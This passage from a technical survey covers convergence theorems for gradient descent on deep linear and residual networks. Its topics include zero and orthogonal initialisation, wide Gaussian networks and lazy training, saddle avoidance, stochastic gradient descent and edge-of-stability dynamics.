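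How slow this is depends on the data. If the inputs vary a hundred times less in one direction than in another, the corresponding eigenvalues differ by a factor of 10,000. The guaranteed rate depends on the smaller eigenvalue, as in linear regression.

### Fixed maps at both ends

Zou, Long and Gu (2020), in *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets*, start from zero in a different way. Their network computes

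B(I + W_L)…(I + W_1)Ax,

where A maps the d inputs to hidden layers of width h, and B maps the last hidden layer to the k outputs. All the blocks W_j start at zero. Training changes only the blocks, while A and B stay fixed.

Let ℓ* be the lowest possible loss, and σ_r(X) the smallest non-zero singular value of the data matrix. Gradient descent converges at a linear rate, for a suitable step size, if

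σ_min(A)² σ_min(B)² / (‖A‖₂‖B‖₂) ≥ C ‖X‖₂ √(ℓ(0) − ℓ*) / σ_r(X)²,

where C is an absolute constant. The data need not be whitened or linearly independent. If A, B and the data are all as in Bartlett, Helmbold and Long's setting, the condition only says that the initial loss must lie below a constant, as in their Theorem 1.

Larger maps A and B amplify each block's effect on the output, so the blocks don't have to move as far. This helps because the proof needs the blocks to stay within about 0.5/L of zero in spectral norm. But larger maps can also raise the initial loss ℓ(0), which is on the other side of the inequality. The maps therefore need to amplify changes in the blocks without amplifying the initial output.

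Gaussian maps achieve this with high probability in a wide network. If r is the rank of X and κ the condition number, a width of order krκ², up to a logarithmic factor, is enough if it also exceeds a multiple of d + k. The number of steps is then of order κ log(1/ε). Neither the width nor the number of steps depends on the depth. Near zero, all L blocks have nearly the same gradient, so together they reduce the loss L times as fast as one block would, which cancels the factor 1/L in the permitted step size. Wu and colleagues use only one layer's contribution in their proof, and their bound grows like L³. But they also train every layer, including the last.

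A deterministic choice of maps needs even less width. Let A copy the d inputs into d hidden units, and let B read the k outputs from k other hidden units and multiply them by a number α. A width of d + k is enough. The two groups share no units, so BA = 0 and the network initially computes the zero map. The initial loss is therefore ½‖Y‖_F² for every α, and any sufficiently large α satisfies the condition.

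Reading the outputs from the units that hold the inputs does not work. With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the network starts at a multiple of the identity. All other hidden units stay at zero, however many there are, so the counterexamples with negative eigenvalues still apply. If the input and output units are separate, the first gradient step changes only the weights from the input units to the output units. These weights start at zero and can move in either direction, so a negative target is no harder to learn than a positive one.

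Zou and colleagues tested this with ten inputs, ten outputs and ten trained layers. They drew 1,000 random inputs and set each desired output to the negative of the input plus a little noise. At widths of 40 and 200, gradient descent got stuck when inputs and outputs shared units, but converged with separate units or with Gaussian maps. In a second comparison, residual networks trained about equally fast at every depth tried, up to 100 layers, while ordinary deep linear networks with Gaussian weights trained more slowly as depth increased.

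They also proved convergence for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random batch of b out of the m training examples. With Gaussian maps, the required width grows by a factor of about (m/b)², and the number of steps is of order κ²(m/b)/ε, up to logarithms. Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about ten times as many steps, which is far slower than a linear rate. Convergence is slower because the gradients of individual examples do not vanish at the best solution, so the random choice of batch keeps disturbing the weights.

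If some linear map fits every example exactly, that disturbance shrinks to zero as the loss approaches zero. Stochastic gradient descent then converges at a linear rate, in about κ²(m/b)² log(1/ε) steps.

### Zero starts in practice

Initialising parts of a residual network to zero was already a practical technique when Wu and colleagues proved their theorem. *Fixup Initialization* (Zhang, Dauphin and Ma, 2019) introduced a way to train residual networks without normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network during training. Fixup initialises the output layer and the last layer of every residual branch to zero. It draws the remaining weights by a standard random method, but shrinks those inside the branches by a larger factor when there are more branches. It also adds trainable scalar multipliers and biases. With Fixup, networks of 10,000 layers trained as stably as networks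 with normalisation, and the method also gave good results in image classification and machine translation.

Wu and colleagues suggest that their theorem partly explains why Fixup works, and both methods do put zeros in the same places. But Zhang and colleagues regard shrinking the other weights as the essential rule, and the zeros as a further improvement. The linear theorem cannot account for that rule, because each linear block is a single matrix that starts at zero and has no other weights to shrink. Wu and colleagues did train their 10,000-layer network on Fashion-MNIST without any shrinking, but they had tuned the step size to the depth, which may have served the same purpose.

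Convergence guarantees for non-linear residual networks are much more limited. Cont, Rossier and Xu (2023), in *Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks*, extend this line of work to smooth non-linear functions, but only when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal to one another and the initial loss is very small. For N examples in d dimensions, with inputs and outputs of length 1, the initial loss must be below about 3 × 10⁻⁸/(N²d). Their network starts close to the identity map, so the desired outputs have to be almost equal to the inputs. They point out that a global theorem is unattainable in their setting because bad local minima exist.

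Zero starts remain common in very deep networks, but they don't prevent failures later in training. In *Mean Mode Screaming*, Lu (2026) trained 400-layer diffusion transformers, which generate images, with the output matrix of every residual branch starting at zero. Training went normally for thousands of steps, then collapsed within a few, and the loss returned almost to its initial level. The internal signals for different parts of the image had become nearly identical, and the network could no longer learn to tell them apart. Smaller step sizes only delayed the collapse, and a standard random start led to the same state more gradually. Lu prevented the collapse by changing how each branch's output joins the main signal, and used this method to train a 1,000-layer network.

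## Wide networks with random starting weights

With random starting weights and layers of width one, training time grows exponentially with depth. Du and Hu (2019) proved in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* that if every hidden layer has enough units, gradient descent from Gaussian weights converges to the global minimum at a linear rate, in about as many steps as ordinary linear regression takes.

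### The theorem for Gaussian weights

Take d inputs, k outputs and hidden layers of width h. The network computes

x ↦ (h^{L−1}k)^{−1/2} W_L…W_1x,

and every weight starts as an independent standard Gaussian number. The factor in front makes this Xavier initialisation, with the scaling moved out of the weights. The loss is half the squared error summed over the training examples. Let r be the rank of the data matrix X, κ the condition number of XᵀX, and Φ a linear map with the lowest loss. If there are several such maps, the theorem can use the one with the smallest spectral norm.

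Apart from logarithmic terms, the theorem asks for

h ≥ C · L · r · κ³ · k · (1 + ‖Φ‖₂²),

where C is an absolute constant, and for a step size η ≤ k/(3L‖X‖₂²). With high probability over the starting weights, each step then multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ηLλ/(4k), where λ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX.

At the largest permitted step size, this factor is 1 − 1/(12κ). The number of steps is therefore of order κ log(1/ε) at any depth, as it is for gradient descent on a single layer, though the constants differ. For κ = 10, the theorem guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of a million within about 1,650 steps, while a single layer with step size 1/‖X‖₂² needs at most 66.

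The theorem does not require whitened data, and there may be more or fewer examples than input dimensions. The target matters only through its size, which affects the required width, so the theorem holds even for outputs unrelated to the inputs. It gives the same guarantee for the target −I as for I, although gradient descent from an identity start fails on −I at even depth.

### The Gram-matrix argument

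The proof for balanced layers follows the end-to-end matrix. Du and Hu follow the network's predictions on the training examples instead. They first remove the part of the desired outputs that no linear map can fit, so that the lowest loss is zero. Let E be the matrix of prediction errors, and write A_i = W_L…W_{i+1} for the layers after layer i and B_i = W_{i−1}…W_1X for the signals that enter it. One step of gradient descent gives

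E(t+1) = E(t) − (η/(h^{L−1}k)) Σ_i A_iA_iᵀ E(t) B_iᵀB_i + terms of order η² and higher.

The sum is linear in E, so multiplying it by its prefactor 1/(h^{L−1}k) gives the same result as multiplying the list of all errors by a matrix P(t). This is a Gram matrix in which each entry is the inner product of the gradients of two of the network's predicted numbers with respect to all the weights. If the eigenvalues of P(t) stay between a > 0 and b, and η is at most 1/b, each step multiplies the size of the error by at most 1 − ηa, up to the higher-order terms. Products of the squared singular values of A_i and B_i bound these eigenvalues, so the proof has to bound those singular values throughout training.

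Random-matrix estimates describe how the layers scale vectors at the start of training. A Gaussian layer of width h multiplies the squared length of a fixed vector by h on average, with a relative fluctuation of about √(2/h). Over L layers, the fluctuations add up to about √(2L/h) on a logarithmic scale. With 100 layers of width 100, this is 1.4, so squared lengths are routinely off by a factor of four. At width 10,000, it is 0.14. The width therefore has to grow in proportion to the depth to keep the fluctuation from growing.

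Du and Hu then extend the estimate from one vector to all vectors. They cover the unit sphere in the k output dimensions with about 300ᵏ points, apply the estimate at every point, and use continuity to extend it to the rest of the sphere. They treat the r directions of the data in the same way. The singular values of A_i then lie between 0.8 and 1.2 times h^{(L−i)/2}, and those of B_i between 0.8σ_min(X) and 1.2σ_max(X) times h^{(i−1)/2}, where σ_min(X) is the smallest non-zero singular value. These bounds hold even though a product of hidden layers alone is a large square matrix with tiny singular values, because A_i ends in only k outputs and B_i begins with only r data directions.

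The last part of the proof shows that training does not spoil these bounds. Suppose the loss has fallen at a linear rate so far. The gradients then shrink geometrically, and no layer has moved further in Frobenius norm than

R = 24 √(kB) ‖X‖₂ / (L σ_min(X)²),

where B is a bound on the initial loss. The width h does not appear in R, but a hidden layer starts with a spectral norm of about 2√h, so in a wide network the movement is relatively small. If h exceeds a large multiple of L³R²κ, all the singular values stay within slightly looser limits, with 0.75 and 1.25 in place of 0.8 and 1.2. The eigenvalues of P(t) then stay between 0.3Lσ_min(X)²/k and 3Lσ_max(X)²/k. The higher-order terms cancel at most a sixth of the guaranteed progress, so the loss falls again at the next step and the induction continues.

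The condition on L³R²κ also explains the width requirement. R² is proportional to 1/L², so only one factor of L remains. Two of the three factors of κ come from R², and the third comes from requiring the movement to be small even along the weakest direction in the data.

### How wide is wide enough

For a network with ten layers, 100 inputs and ten outputs, with full-rank data and a target of spectral norm 1, the formula without the constant C gives the following widths.

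| Data | κ | Required width, divided by C |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened | 1 | 20,000 |
| Spread differs by a factor of about 3 between directions | 10 | 20 million |
| Spread differs by a factor of 100 | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

A condition number of 10 is mild for real data, but it alone multiplies the required width by 1,000. One hidden layer of width 20 million has 4 × 10¹⁴ weights, even though the map it helps to learn has only 1,000 entries. Du and Hu leave C unspecified, but the explicit factors in their proof multiply to more than 100,000, so no one could build a network of the required width. The theorem's useful result is that this width is polynomial and grows almost linearly with depth.

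Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which adds momentum, lowers the number of steps from order κ to order √κ. However, the proof in *A Convergence Analysis of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method* (Liu, Tao and Pan, 2022) raises the width requirement from κ³ to κ⁵.

### Orthogonal starting weights

Hu and colleagues made the required width independent of depth by drawing the starting weights differently. Each hidden layer starts as √h times a random orthogonal matrix. The first layer starts with perpendicular columns of length √h, and the last layer with perpendicular rows of the same length. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths exactly, so there are no random fluctuations to accumulate across layers. At every depth, any product of neighbouring layers that leaves out at least one layer has equal singular values.

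The required width is now

h ≥ C · r̃ · κ² · k · (1 + ‖Φ‖₂²),

again up to a logarithmic term, and h must also be at least the number of inputs. Here r̃ = ‖X‖_F²/‖X‖₂² is the stable rank of the data, which never exceeds the rank. The number of steps is still of order κ log(1/ε). With ten layers and κ = 10, the example above needs a width of at most 200,000C instead of 20 million times C, and the figure is the same for a thousand layers. (The two theorems have different constants.)

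Preserving lengths exactly at the start is not enough to make the required width independent of depth, because the weights also move during training. In a Gaussian network, the proof allows products of hidden layers to amplify a signal by a factor of order √L, which also amplifies the effect of any movement in the weights. Orthogonal layers do not amplify signals, so it is enough for √h to be large compared with LR. Since R is proportional to 1/L, this condition does not depend on depth.

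With Gaussian starting weights, the required width must grow with depth, because Hu and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound on the number of steps for networks narrower than about L^{1−γ}. Leaving out any one layer still leaves a long run of Gaussian layers on one side of it, which shrinks every signal exponentially, so every layer's gradient is exponentially small. As in Shamir's proof, gradient descent then needs exponentially many steps to move the weights far enough for the gradients to grow. The linear dependence on depth in Du and Hu's width requirement is therefore nearly the best possible for Gaussian starts.

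Hu and colleagues tested Gaussian and orthogonal starting weights on 16 random examples with 1,024 inputs and ten outputs, using widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700. They recorded the loss after 1,258 and 10,000 steps. The width a network needed to train grew in proportion to depth with Gaussian weights, but was nearly the same at every depth with orthogonal weights.

The experiments confirm how the required width scales, but not that it must be as large as the theorem requires. For data of this kind, the formula gives a width of roughly 18,000 before the constant is included, and the theorem also requires the width to be at least the number of inputs, 1,024. Every width in this comparison was below 1,024, yet orthogonal networks still trained.

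Earlier experiments on non-linear networks had linked orthogonal weights to much faster training. Researchers explained this by dynamical isometry, meaning that a network at its starting weights changes the lengths of all small signals by about the same factor. That explanation covered only the start of training. The theorem shows that, in linear networks, the advantage lasts until convergence.

### Lazy training

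Both proofs work by keeping the weights so close to their start that P(t) hardly changes. A network with one input, one output and h hidden units shows what this implies. For the input 1 it computes f = (1/√h) Σ a_ib_i. With target y, gradient flow gives

df/dt = −S (f − y), where S = (1/h) Σ (a_i² + b_i²).

Here S is the entire Gram matrix, and S² − 4f²/h stays constant during training. Gaussian weights give S ≈ 2 at the start. If f starts at 0 and the target is 1, S ends at 2√(1 + 1/h). S grows by 41% with one hidden unit, by 0.5% with 100 and by 0.005% with 10,000. In a wide network, f therefore follows almost exactly the equation of linear regression with a fixed rate of 2. Each weight moves by only about 1/√h, but together these movements are enough to move f from 0 to 1.

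Researchers call this lazy training. The network stays close to its first-order approximation around the starting weights throughout training, and this approximation is linear in the weights. The inner products of the gradients at the start define the neural tangent kernel, and they determine how the predictions evolve as long as they stay fixed. In a wide deep linear network, P(t) is close to L/k times XᵀX for each output, so the network trains like a single layer on the same data with a rescaled step size.

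That explains why none of the earlier obstacles appears and why the theorem describes so little of what depth does. In the balanced networks of Arora, Cohen and Hazan, the preconditioner enlarges updates along directions that are already strong in W, and this is how depth affects training. In the lazy regime, the preconditioner is almost constant and the hidden layers barely adapt to the data, so there is little feature learning.

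Wendin and Altafini note that a suitable initialisation can produce lazy training in narrow networks and avoid it in infinitely wide ones. The small example avoids lazy training if the factor in front is 1/h instead of 1/√h and training runs h times faster to compensate. The conserved quantity then becomes S² − 4f², and S grows from 2 to 2√2, an increase of 41%, at every width.

Zhang and Peyré use this second scaling, called mean-field scaling, in their theorem on two-layer networks. If the weights of each hidden unit are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with a positive support gap, a width proportional to the rank of its covariance matrix preserves nearly all of the convergence rate, with high probability. For ordinary Gaussian weights, the rank is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs. With 100 inputs and ten outputs, the required width is a constant times 110,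 regardless of the target and the condition number, though poorly conditioned data still slow training. Two-layer networks therefore don't need an enormous width or lazy training to converge at a linear rate.

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, describe how deeper linear networks train from random weights in the limit of large width and large amounts of random data. Under mean-field scaling, wider networks perform better and the best step size carries over from one width to another, whereas it shifts with width under the scaling that leads to lazy training. These results describe the training path asymptotically, so they complement the finite-width guarantees.

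### The same argument for non-linear networks

Around the same time, several groups proved convergence for non-linear networks by similar means. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, studied deep networks whose units replace negative values with zero. They assumed that any two training inputs are at least a fixed distance apart, and that the width exceeds a polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of that distance. Under these assumptions, gradient descent from random Gaussian weights brings the squared training error to zero at a linear rate. They showed that the gradient near the starting weights is large whenever the loss is large, and that gradient descent converges before it leaves this region.

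A non-linear network can also depart from its linear approximation when units switch between zero and positive output as the weights move. Much of the proof shows that few units switch. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also proved that, at these widths, the trained network nearly coincides with its neural tangent kernel model, a result previously known only for infinite width.

Du and Hu say this theorem requires a width of the 30th power of the number of examples times the 30th power of the depth, which is 10¹²⁰ for 1,000 examples and ten layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are too large for practical use and attribute most of the excess to worst-case treatment of the kink at zero.

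Later work reduced the required network size, mostly for shallow networks or particular losses. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) reviews several of these results. One, by Cao and Gu, needs a width of order n⁷, where n is the number of examples. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need only more than n² weights, or about a million for 1,000 examples. For two-layer networks with logistic loss, Ji and Telgarsky reduced the width to a power of a logarithm, using a property that deep networks lack. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that most proofs of a linear rate still assume a very large width, infinitesimal steps, special starting weights or squared loss.

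Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, extended Du and Hu's method to training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The penalty pulls every layer towards zero, so the weights stay close to a shrinking copy of their starting values instead of the starting values themselves. The training error falls at a linear rate to a level set by the penalty and stays near that level for a bounded number of steps. The required width is the output dimension times the stable rank of the data, times an unspecified polynomial in the depth and the condition number. In the experiments, widths of 400 to 1,000 were enough.

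Theorems from 2026 that apply outside the lazy regime give weaker guarantees. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers a broad family of networks, including transformers, and permits step sizes that do not shrink with the largest width. In one version, a single block near the output must be wider than the number of examples times the data dimension, and the other layers can be narrow. For 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, that block must be more than 100,000 wide. The theorem guarantees only that gradient descent gets close to a stationary point. Every stationary point outside a set of weights of measure zero is a global minimum, but gradient descent may still approach stationary points inside that set.

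*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) shows that gradient flow, if it converges, reaches a global minimum for two-layer networks and for attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different positions. The result applies in the limit of infinitely many units or attention heads.

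## Convergence from almost any start, with noisy gradients and large steps

The convergence guarantees so far restrict the starting weights or require very wide layers. Other theorems cover every start outside a set of measure zero, meaning a set without volume, such as a line in the plane. Weights drawn from a continuous random distribution miss such a set with probability one. However, these theorems give no convergence rate. In the two-weight example, the delay near the saddle grows without bound as the start approaches the line w_1 = w_2, so no single time limit could hold for almost every start.

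### Bounded paths and strict saddles

The first step is to show that every gradient-flow path converges to a critical point. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, name two ways this could fail. The weights could grow without bound, or they could keep moving along a continuous family of critical points without converging to any one of them. Łojasiewicz's theorem rules out the second possibility for bounded paths, because every bounded gradient-flow path of an analytic function converges to a single critical point. The squared loss of a deep linear network is a polynomial in the weights and therefore analytic, so it remains to show that the paths are bounded.

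If the examples span the input space, the end-to-end matrix W stays bounded because the loss never rises. This does not yet bound the layers, since one could grow while another shrinks. The conserved matrices W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ prevent that. If they all have spectral norm at most δ, then

‖W_j‖₂² ≤ ‖W‖₂^{2/L} + (L+1)²δ

for every layer, as Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021) show in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*. Chitour, Liao and Couillet had already used the conserved matrices to prove that gradient flow converges to a critical point at every depth.

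The second step deals with strict saddles, where the loss curves downward in some direction. Near such a saddle, any movement along the downward direction grows, so the starts whose paths stay nearby lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, which has measure zero. Every path that ends at the saddle must eventually enter this surface. Running gradient flow backwards maps sets of measure zero to sets of measure zero, so the starts of these paths also have measure zero. The saddles of a linear network form continuous families, but countably many small neighbourhoods cover them, and a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses the same argument for gradient flow on curved spaces.

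### Depth two and beyond

Chitour and colleagues conjectured that, for almost every data set and almost every start, gradient flow reaches a global minimum at any depth. They called this the overfitting conjecture because the trained network would equal the least-squares solution, which can fit the training data much better than new data. They assume that there are at least as many examples as inputs, at least as many inputs as outputs, and no hidden layer narrower than the output. They also assume that X and Y have full rank and that the target has distinct singular values. They proved the conjecture for one hidden layer (L = 2).

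Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019), in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, assumed only that XXᵀ has full rank. With two layers, they again found that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start. With three or more, they proved only that, for almost every start, the limit of W has the lowest loss among all matrices of some rank k, and the theorem does not determine k in advance.

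With whitened data, the best matrix of rank k keeps the k largest singular values of Φ and sets the rest to zero. In the earlier example with ten outputs, the theorem leaves only 11 of the 1,024 possible limits for W, one for each k from 0 to 10, and only the one with k = 10 is a global minimum.

Nguegnang and colleagues extended these results from gradient flow to gradient descent. Like Arora and colleagues, they use induction to show that the drift of the conserved matrices stays small. The permitted step size depends on the initial loss and imbalance, but it does not shrink exponentially with depth. For the two-weight example near (1, 1), it is about 0.02, which is small but usable.

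Because the step-size limit depends on the start, their theorem covers almost every start in a bounded set. The step sizes must either be constant or tend to zero no faster than 1/t, where t is the step number. They must also be chosen before training, so the theorem does not cover step sizes that adapt to the weights. The theorem does not rule out very long training either. Shamir's scalar networks eventually converge, but they need exponentially many steps.

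### Why non-strict saddles block the proof

At a non-strict saddle, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, and such a saddle can attract a set of starting points with positive volume. A simple example is the function x³. Its derivative is zero at x = 0, which is neither a minimum nor a maximum, yet gradient flow converges there from every positive x. The Hessian alone cannot identify a saddle, since, as Wendin and Altafini point out, it is also zero at the minimum of x⁴/4.

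In networks with three or more layers, a critical point at which W is the best matrix of rank k can be a non-strict saddle. The argument for strict saddles does not apply to such points, so Bah and colleagues could not rule out ranks below the largest possible.

Under gradient flow, it is easy to show that almost no starting point converges to the origin. The conserved matrices are all zero there, so only exactly balanced starts can converge to it, and these have measure zero. This argument fails at saddles where W contains some of the singular values, because the conserved matrices need not be zero there.

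Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, found a more general method. Near a saddle, the lowest-order terms of the loss form a polynomial P whose terms all have the same degree. They study P on the unit sphere, where each point is a direction away from the saddle. A saddle is weakly strict if P curves downward along the sphere at every point where P is not negative and has zero gradient along the sphere. This curvature lets nearby paths turn away. The function x³ fails this test because its "sphere" is two separate points, so a path cannot turn from one direction to the other.

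They prove that weakly strict saddles attract only a measure-zero set of starting points, provided that the directions with zero gradient are isolated from one another. The theorem applies to ½(w_1w_2w_3 − 1)², which has 14 such directions at the origin, all isolated. The origin of a deep linear network is also weakly strict whenever XYᵀ is not zero. But if the hidden layers have two or more units, rotating those units moves the zero-gradient directions continuously without changing the loss, so these directions are never isolated. Achour and colleagues conjecture that isolation is unnecessary. A proof could extend the theorem to many more saddles of linear networks, though they have shown weak strictness for only some of these saddles.

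### Rates from general starts

Convergence is fully understood in one case beyond depth two, where the data are whitened, the layers are balanced and one layer has a single unit. The end-to-end matrix then has rank one and can be written W = s·uvᵀ, with unit vectors u and v and s > 0. Eftekhari (2020) proved a linear convergence rate when W starts large enough and sufficiently aligned with the leading singular directions of Φ. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2022), in *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer*, removed this restriction on the starting point and determined where each path ends.

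Their equations make the outcome easy to see. Let σ_1 > σ_2 > … be the singular values of Φ, and let c_i be the component of u along the i-th output direction of Φ plus the component of v along the matching input direction. Gradient flow gives

dc_i/dt = s^{1−2/L} (σ_i − uᵀΦv) c_i.

No c_i changes sign, and c_1 grows relative to all the others because σ_1 is the largest. If c_1 starts non-zero, W converges to the best rank-one approximation of Φ, which is the global minimum for this network. If c_1 starts at zero, the first non-zero c_i determines the limit, which is a saddle. The starts with c_1 = 0 have measure zero among balanced starts.

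The speed of convergence depends on how small |c_1| is. If u and v start badly aligned, s first shrinks, and with three or more layers the factor s^{1−2/L} then also slows the turning. In this phase, the alignment may improve only as a power of t. Once s begins to grow, convergence becomes linear. Chen and colleagues saw the same long delays in experiments with gradient descent. They describe extending the result to networks without a one-unit layer as a challenging open problem.

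*Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, at depth three or more, gradient descent with finite steps almost surely converges efficiently to a global minimum from random balanced weights near zero. The proof analyses gradient flow, then shows that gradient descent stays close to it. The two paths can separate quickly where the Hessian has strongly negative eigenvalues, so the proof bounds how negative those eigenvalues get along the gradient flow path.

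At depth two, convergence rates can be proved without assuming balance. The standard tool is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which, when the lowest loss is zero, is ½‖∇ℓ‖² ≥ μℓ for some μ > 0. If the curvature is also at most K, gradient descent with η = 1/K multiplies the loss by at most 1 − μ/K at each step. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025) show in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* that no constants μ and K hold for all weights of a two-layer network. In the two-weight example, the largest valid μ at each point is w_1² + w_2², which is zero at the origin, and the curvature grows without limit along the valley of minima.

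They therefore compute local values of μ and K from the current loss and the singular values of the layers. Suitable step sizes keep the imbalance close to its initial value, which bounds these local constants throughout training. The resulting linear rate holds at finite width for any smooth, strongly convex loss, and the step size may increase during training. Near a minimum, the two-layer rate is worse than the single-layer rate by at most a factor of the condition number of the map that turns the single-layer gradient into the two-layer one. Earlier analyses gave the square of that factor.

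Xu and colleagues describe the permitted starting weights as general, but the rate depends on them. This is unavoidable, because no theorem can guarantee a positive rate from (1, 1) in the two-weight example with small steps. Zhang and Peyré's rate depends on the support gap. They extend their two-layer result to heavy-ball momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, provided the damping strength is within a range that depends on the initial energy.

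### Independent Gaussian layers of moderate width

In 2018, Arora and colleagues left open whether gradient descent converges from independent Gaussian layers of moderate width, and the question is still only partly settled. In *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe their theorem as the first global guarantee for deep linear networks with random weights outside the lazy regime. It covers four square layers that start as small, independent Gaussian matrices, and bounds the training time by a polynomial in the dimension.

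The result does not answer the original question because it requires two conditions. All singular values of Φ must be equal, so Φ is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix. Training must also strongly penalise imbalance between neighbouring layers, and plain gradient descent has no such penalty.

For real weights, the theorem guarantees success with a probability of only about one half, because the determinant of W may start with the wrong sign. Under gradient flow from exactly balanced layers, the rank of W never changes in finite time, so its determinant cannot cross zero. Half of the random balanced starts have a determinant with the wrong sign and can never reach Φ. Luo and colleagues prove failure for these starts, and the strong penalty pushes independent layers towards balance, where the same obstacle applies. With complex weights, the determinant can go around zero, and the guarantee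 holds with high probability. These results do not contradict the overfitting conjecture, because exactly balanced starts have measure zero and the conjecture concerns training without a penalty.

There still seems to be no convergence theorem at moderate width for an arbitrary target and no penalty. The hard part is following the weights past later saddles, rather than controlling them at the start. Watanabe and colleagues show that if the depth is fixed and the hidden widths grow in proportion to the input dimension, Gaussian layers of scale s very probably have spectral norms of at most order s. In their networks with one output, the product of all layers after the first has length of order s^{L−1}.

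### Stochastic gradient descent

A step of stochastic gradient descent can raise the full loss, so a proof can no longer rely on a steadily falling loss to keep the weights bounded. Special starting weights avoid this problem, as in the residual networks of Zou and colleagues.

Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, allow any start, but add the penalty

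λ(½ Σ_j ‖W_j‖_F²)^β, with λ > 0 and β ≥ L.

The condition on β ensures that the penalty's gradient outweighs the loss gradient when the weights are large. If R is the overall size of the weights, the gradient of the squared loss on any batch grows at most like R^{2L−1}. The penalty's gradient grows like R^{2β−1}, and a descent step along it moves the weights straight towards zero. If β = L, the two grow equally fast, and λ must exceed a threshold that depends on the data. Ordinary weight decay has β = 1, which is too weak for this proof at any depth above one.

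The step sizes must shrink slowly enough for their sum to diverge, but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. They must also stay within an upper limit, either fixed in advance or adapted to the current weights. With probability one, the penalised loss then converges, and both its gradient and the distance from the weights to the set of critical points tend to zero. The proof compares stochastic gradient descent with gradient flow on the penalised loss. As the steps shrink, the gap between the two paths over any fixed length of time also shrinks, and the penalised loss falls along gradient flow.

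The critical points need not be minima. The origin is a critical point at every depth above one, and stochastic gradient descent that starts there never leaves. The penalty also moves the minima, so even a global minimum of the penalised loss generally has a higher training error than the least-squares solution.

Nguegnang and colleagues tested networks with three and four layers on 300 random examples, using batches of 30. For three layers they set β = 5 and λ = 10⁻⁵, and the limit fixed in advance then allows a first step size of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵, while the adaptive limit allows 1. Training with the adaptive limit was faster. The weights also stayed bounded when the step sizes shrank more slowly than the theorem allows, so its conditions are probably stricter than necessary. It is still an open question whether the weights stay bounded without the penalty.

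### Steps at the edge of stability

The theorems for full gradients usually require steps so small that the loss never rises, a condition that practical training often breaks. If the loss has curvature S in some direction near a minimum, each step multiplies a small deviation in that direction by 1 − ηS, so the deviation shrinks only if S is below 2/η. The largest such curvature is called the sharpness. According to *Edge Flow* (2026), researchers observed in 2021 that gradient descent on neural networks consistently operates with the sharpness close to 2/η, a regime known as the edge of stability.

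Training can continue there because the oscillations reduce the sharpness. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes this mechanism, called self-stabilisation. Once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights jump back and forth along the steepest direction, and higher-order terms of the loss turn the jumps into a slow drift towards flatter regions.

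Two scalar weights with target 1 show how this works. When the error is g = w_1w_2 − 1, a step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance q = w_1² − w_2² by exactly 1 − η²g². Oscillations of moderate size therefore shrink the imbalance. The sharpness at a minimum is √(q² + 4), so a smaller imbalance means a flatter minimum.

With η = 0.5, a minimum is stable only if its sharpness is below 4. The minimum with the same imbalance as the start (2, 0.52) has sharpness 4.2. From this start, the loss first rises from 0.0008 to about 0.02 over 19 steps. By then the imbalance has shrunk enough for the oscillations to die out, and the weights settle at a minimum with sharpness 3.8. But from (3, 0.34), the oscillations grow too fast. Once |ηg| exceeds √2, each step increases the imbalance, and the weights diverge.

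That divergence requires the gradient to grow without limit, as it does for squared error. *Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization* (Gan, 2026) studies two layers with a convex loss whose gradient is bounded. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is one such loss when it has a finite minimum. The paper proves that if the step size is below a limit that depends only on the loss function, the weights stay bounded and the loss converges from every start, even near minima too sharp to be stable.

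For scalar weights, if |g| never exceeds M, any η below 1/M keeps the factor 1 − η²g² between 0 and 1, so the imbalance can never grow. For matrices, the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ can increase during a step, so Gan adds correction terms to obtain a quantity that always decreases. The loss may still converge to its value at a saddle, and the weights need not converge at all. Gan constructs a loss function for which they circle forever among critical points with the same loss.

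With squared error and more than two layers, oscillations can persist. Balanced minima are the flattest. For L scalar layers and a target μ > 0, their sharpness is Lμ^{2−2/L}, so every minimum is unstable if the step size η exceeds 2/(Lμ^{2−2/L}).

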